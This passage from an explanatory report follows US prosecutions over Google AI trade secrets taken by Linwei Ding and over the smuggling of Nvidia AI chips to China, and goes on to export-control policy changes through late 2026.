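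| December 2023 | Downloaded the earlier files to his own laptop and uploaded 66 new ones | A state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai |

Ding had contacts with the Chinese state that autumn. In early November an executive at Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, offered to invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus's founder. Ding met officials in Chongqing the next day. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute in Sichuan, and Ding listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer.

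But a thief's later plans do not always show why he stole. Someone who steals a van in April for his own delivery business, then offers in October to make deliveries for the city council, may not have stolen it for the council.

Prosecutors first asked the court to infer Ding's earlier intention from his later conduct. One of them, Casey Boome, argued that a reasonable jury could find that as early as May 2022 Ding had planned to work with state bodies. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May 2026. The messages shown at trial mostly support Chhabria's view. While Ding was uploading the files, he was working for a private start-up and seeking money from private funds. He met with state bodies after those funds had turned him down.

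Prosecutors could also try to close the gap with the December 2023 download, because by then Ding was certainly seeking state customers. Chhabria objected that Ding had already stolen the information. Each upload could count as a separate theft because it contained different material, but the download only moved the same material to another device. Prosecutors replied that the uploads and the download were different means of committing the same crime, involving the same secrets and goal, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

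The prosecutors' reading is plausible. The law covers the original taking of trade secrets, copying them, and knowingly possessing stolen ones, and the indictment listed downloading among the forbidden acts. Their bigger problem was that the counts ended in April 2023 and, as Chhabria told them in June, they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Grant Fondo, a lawyer for Ding, said they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences". An appeals court could therefore disagree with Chhabria about what counts as a new theft and still uphold the acquittal.

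On 20 August Chhabria entered a judgment of acquittal on all seven espionage counts, meaning that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give officials the secrets. At most, he found, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023 (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

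The phrase about making money leaves some doubt about whether the charges would have survived even if Ding had met Lingang before he copied anything. In 2025 Chhabria had accepted that intending to provide services to government bodies could satisfy the statute. A supplier normally wants to profit from a customer and knows that the customer will benefit too. The earlier meeting would have made the prosecutors' case much stronger, but they might still have had to argue over whether Ding was helping the state or just selling to it.

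Two other cases show how much the outcome depends on the facts. In 2025 a New York jury convicted Ji Wang, a former scientist at the glass company Corning, of economic espionage over laser technology. Prosecutors said he was already negotiating with Chinese government bodies when he took the files. State ownership of a defendant does not guarantee a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang, a state-owned group, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reported that the trial, over DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, had begun only days earlier.

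### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution on the seven remaining theft counts. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that the proper sentencing range was zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The prison term is about three times as long as the one Xiaolang Zhang, the former Apple engineer, received for a single count. A sentence of less than a year may matter to Ding, who is not a US citizen, because immigration law treats theft with a sentence of a year or more as an aggravated felony, which usually leads to deportation.

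Reports of the fine differ, probably because one contains a typographical error. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000.

In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus funds (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions are an administrative measure, so the State Department did not have to prove its case to a jury. Neither indictment named MiraclePlus as a defendant, and prosecutors had portrayed it as a target of Ding's lies. But it had invested in a company whose founder openly promised to replicate Google's system.

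Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can also appeal Chhabria's acquittal without violating the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same crime, because an appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. When Chhabria issued the acquittal, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

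## Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips to China, 2025–2026

Prosecutors had trouble proving whom Ding meant to help, but they don't have to prove that in a chip-smuggling case. They need to show where the chips were going and what the sender knew, and shipping papers, bank transfers and group chats can be good evidence of both.

### Which chips needed a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a court filing by BIS agent Tyler Fox, summarises the rules. They apply to exports to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and the main test is a score called total processing performance. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and a lower-scoring chip can also need one if it packs a lot of computing power into a small area.

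The score is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 scores about three times as much. A second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, covered chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first. The H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, came out after that and needed a licence from the start, as did the more powerful Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300.

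### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025 prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation by BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October. KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case.

Hao Global had been inactive for about ten years when Hsu began buying chips through it in October 2024, using a vacant office suite as its address, according to Covering Katy News. His supplier was the computer maker Lenovo. In the first deal, he paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight H100s. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. Hsu described the goods on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers", and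 a courier flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork. The court documents show no sign that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

The second deal was larger, at $55.6 million for 300 boards carrying 2,400 GPUs. The buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, but Hsu told Lenovo the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025.

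The smugglers then sent chips through warehouses around New York. This part of the account rests mainly on allegations against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who deny the charges. Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that investigators believe does not exist. One worker told agents he had done this four or five times and that Gong paid him in cash or by cheque. He said he suspected "it was not a good thing", according to another BIS agent's affidavit (O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*). The export papers described the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". The Wire China reported that these shipments went to Canada, and probably on to China.

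In May 2025, an informant told agents about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent went there and saw workers changing the labels. The Bureau of Industry and Security then removed the chips. The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered him $1 million to return them, provided they could inspect the goods first.

Yuan ran the American subsidiary of Asiacom, a Beijing data-centre company. He allegedly helped organise six inspectors, at least four of them his employees, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Agents watched on surveillance cameras as the inspectors compared the boxes with photographs of the original Nvidia labels. An associate then wired the $1 million to an account that the government controlled. BIS detained the chips when trucks came for them the next day.

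Fox also alleged that Yuan discussed inventing a customer so that BIS would release the chips. For a separate shipment, Yuan allegedly told an employee to leave off the fake labels because they would look suspicious. Yuan's charge requires a wilful violation, and if a jury believes these allegations, it will be hard for him to argue that he misunderstood the rules.

Several sums in the case are close to $50 million, and reports sometimes confuse them. Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy about 7,000 chips worth $160.8 million but paid only $53 million, according to Covering Katy News. They received more than $50 million from China to fund the purchases. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked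 AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

The estimate of what arrived is plausible. Hsu's chips cost about $23,000 each, so the boards stopped in Atlanta were worth around $6 million. Subtracting that from the $53 million he paid leaves about $47 million. The true figure would be lower if agents also seized some of his chips in New Jersey, though another vendor, in Massachusetts, supplied some of the pallets there.

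Hsu faces up to ten years in prison. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no sentence had become public by early December. He agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, and judges often postpone sentencing until a cooperating defendant has testified. Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026, and no verdict has become public since.

### The other main cases

Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025. They alleged that the pair's company, ALX Solutions, had exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, including H100s. The Justice Department said the defendants' phones contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

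On 16 January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in federal court in Los Angeles to a conspiracy involving AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough (2026), in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June, a judge in the same federal district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The court, the charge and the value fit the ALX case, so the person sentenced was probably Geng or Yang, but Law360's summaries of the two hearings don't give a name. The sentence is two days longer than Ding's but could mean less time in prison, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year.

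In the much smaller Tampa case, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never completed a property deal. They alleged that the group exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million from China. They also alleged that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

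The outcome for the four is unclear. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the Tampa accusations as allegations on 1 December 2026. It mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence among the five cases it reviewed, but did not specify which defendants the judgments or the ruling involved.

#### Super Micro's servers

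The largest case by far came in March 2026, when prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Steven Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The three allegedly conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Dennis describes that figure as Super Micro's sales to a pass-through firm in Southeast Asia, which allegedly forwarded $510 million worth, containing B200 and H200 chips, to China. The other $2 billion worth may also have gone to China, since the alleged conspiracy covers the whole amount.

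Much of the indictment concerns inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at dummy units that didn't work and that the real servers had already gone to China. That December, according to EconoTimes' account of the indictment, a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

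Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice (China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026)). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is next due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

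In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a separate case and alleged that 74 of 130 Nvidia B300 servers had entered China.

#### The $300 million case in California

The newest American case is against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. Prosecutors announced his arrest in early October 2026. They allege that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips, and that $176 million moved through wire payments. Uko (2026) reported in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* that the servers allegedly travelled to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. No plea from Lui had become public by early December.

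### How much of the smuggling prosecutors have found

Dennis adds up the Houston, Tampa, Super Micro and Earthmade cases and gets about $974 million in diverted chips and servers, but this total combines figures that measure different things.

| Case | Amount in the total | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $510 million | Servers allegedly forwarded to China |
| Earthmade | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled |
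| Houston (Gatekeeper) | $160 million | Chips that Hsu exported or tried to export |
| Tampa | $3.89 million | Payments allegedly received from China |

The total would fall to about $864 million if the Houston case were counted only by the value of the chips that probably arrived. The Super Micro and Earthmade cases account for more than four-fifths of the original total, and Sun is the only defendant in those cases known to have admitted anything.

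Independent estimates are higher, though very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. At the prices Hsu paid, 140,000 chips would cost about $3.2 billion. The roughly 2,200 chips that got through in his case would be less than 2 percent of the 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, slightly more than Dennis's total for all four cases.

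If prosecutors in the Super Micro case prove that the full $2.5 billion went to China, a single scheme would account for a large share of the smuggling that researchers estimated. Investigators would then do better to watch a few very large buyers than to chase hundreds of small traders. Grunewald told The Wire China that many smugglers seem to him to be opportunists, traders with a legitimate business who discover how profitable it is to resell GPUs.

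Nvidia says it sells mainly to well-known partners who help it comply with the rules. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because such systems are complex and Nvidia doesn't support or repair restricted products. The spokesperson also said China had more than enough domestic chips for its military.

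Nvidia's argument about data centres is stronger for the Houston case than for the Super Micro one. Leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands of chips, so the 7,000 in the Houston case would be of little help to a Chinese competitor. But a buyer of thousands of finished servers doesn't have to cobble anything together. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's probably couldn't supply the largest training clusters but might still supply research institutes or military users, who often run simulations on smaller ones. None of the defendants' guilty pleas establishes who ended up using the chips.

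On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes. Earlier that month, YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported on a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. After Nvidia's lawyer called Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, investigators learned that they had to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. The department has not said who gave the order, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the call led to it.

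### Trump's approval of H200 sales

At the Gatekeeper press conference, Ganjei compared the smuggled chips with the less powerful ones that Washington allowed China to buy. He said the difference was between "shooting a bullet and throwing a bullet". The same day, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, with the US government taking 25 percent (Axios' *DOJ* (2025)). The H200 was one of the two models Hsu had admitted smuggling.

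In January 2026 BIS put the change into its rules. It now reviews licence applications for chips of this class case by case, rather than refusing them by default. The conditions for exporters include independent testing of the chips in the United States and a limit on sales to China relative to American sales. The new policy did not cover Blackwell chips, including the B200s in the Super Micro case.

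The H200 still needed a licence. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, told CyberScoop for its article *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* that prosecutors must enforce the law as it stood when the defendants acted. She added that the government can attach conditions to legal sales, while smuggled chips go to unknown users. Her first point is probably enough to protect the convictions, because neither export offence depends on whether the chip endangered the country.

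The policy change could matter more at sentencing. Prosecutors have described these exports as a serious threat to national security, and a defence lawyer can now reply that the president approved sales of the same model. Although the H100 and A100 are less powerful than the H200, this argument is weaker for them than it first appears, because the smugglers avoided every check that a legal buyer would face. It helps little with Blackwell chips.

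Legal sales might also reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but China may limit those sales. Its regulators were discussing requiring companies to justify buying H200s instead of Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by CyberScoop. Companies that want Blackwell chips still have a reason to use smugglers. In early 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips.

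### Renting chips abroad, and the new licence rule

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without moving them to China. If it rents computing time at a data centre in Malaysia, its engineers can train a model over the internet while the chips stay where the exporter declared they would. Export controls apply to the shipment of the chips, so this can be legal.

Another gap is that a sale inside the United States is not an export, even if a Chinese company owns the buyer. In November 2026 a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The Southeast Asian companies may have used the chips themselves, so this doesn't prove diversion,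 but each resale makes it harder for the original supplier to know who is using the chips.

In response to the risk of diversion, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, EconoTimes reported. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case had said that shipments declared for Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence at the time. The export papers could therefore look valid when the chips left the country, and investigators had to find out where they went next. Under the new rule, shipping to most buyers in those countries without a licence is itself a violation, so prosecutors won't have to trace the chips to China.

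The exception for American buyers could be a weakness. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American companies on paper, and a smuggler might try to qualify by setting up a front company in Texas. How well the rule works will depend on whether officials check a company's owners and funding as well as its address. BIS may not have enough staff for that. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, has pointed out that a single shipment of high-end chips cost more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget, CyberScoop reported.
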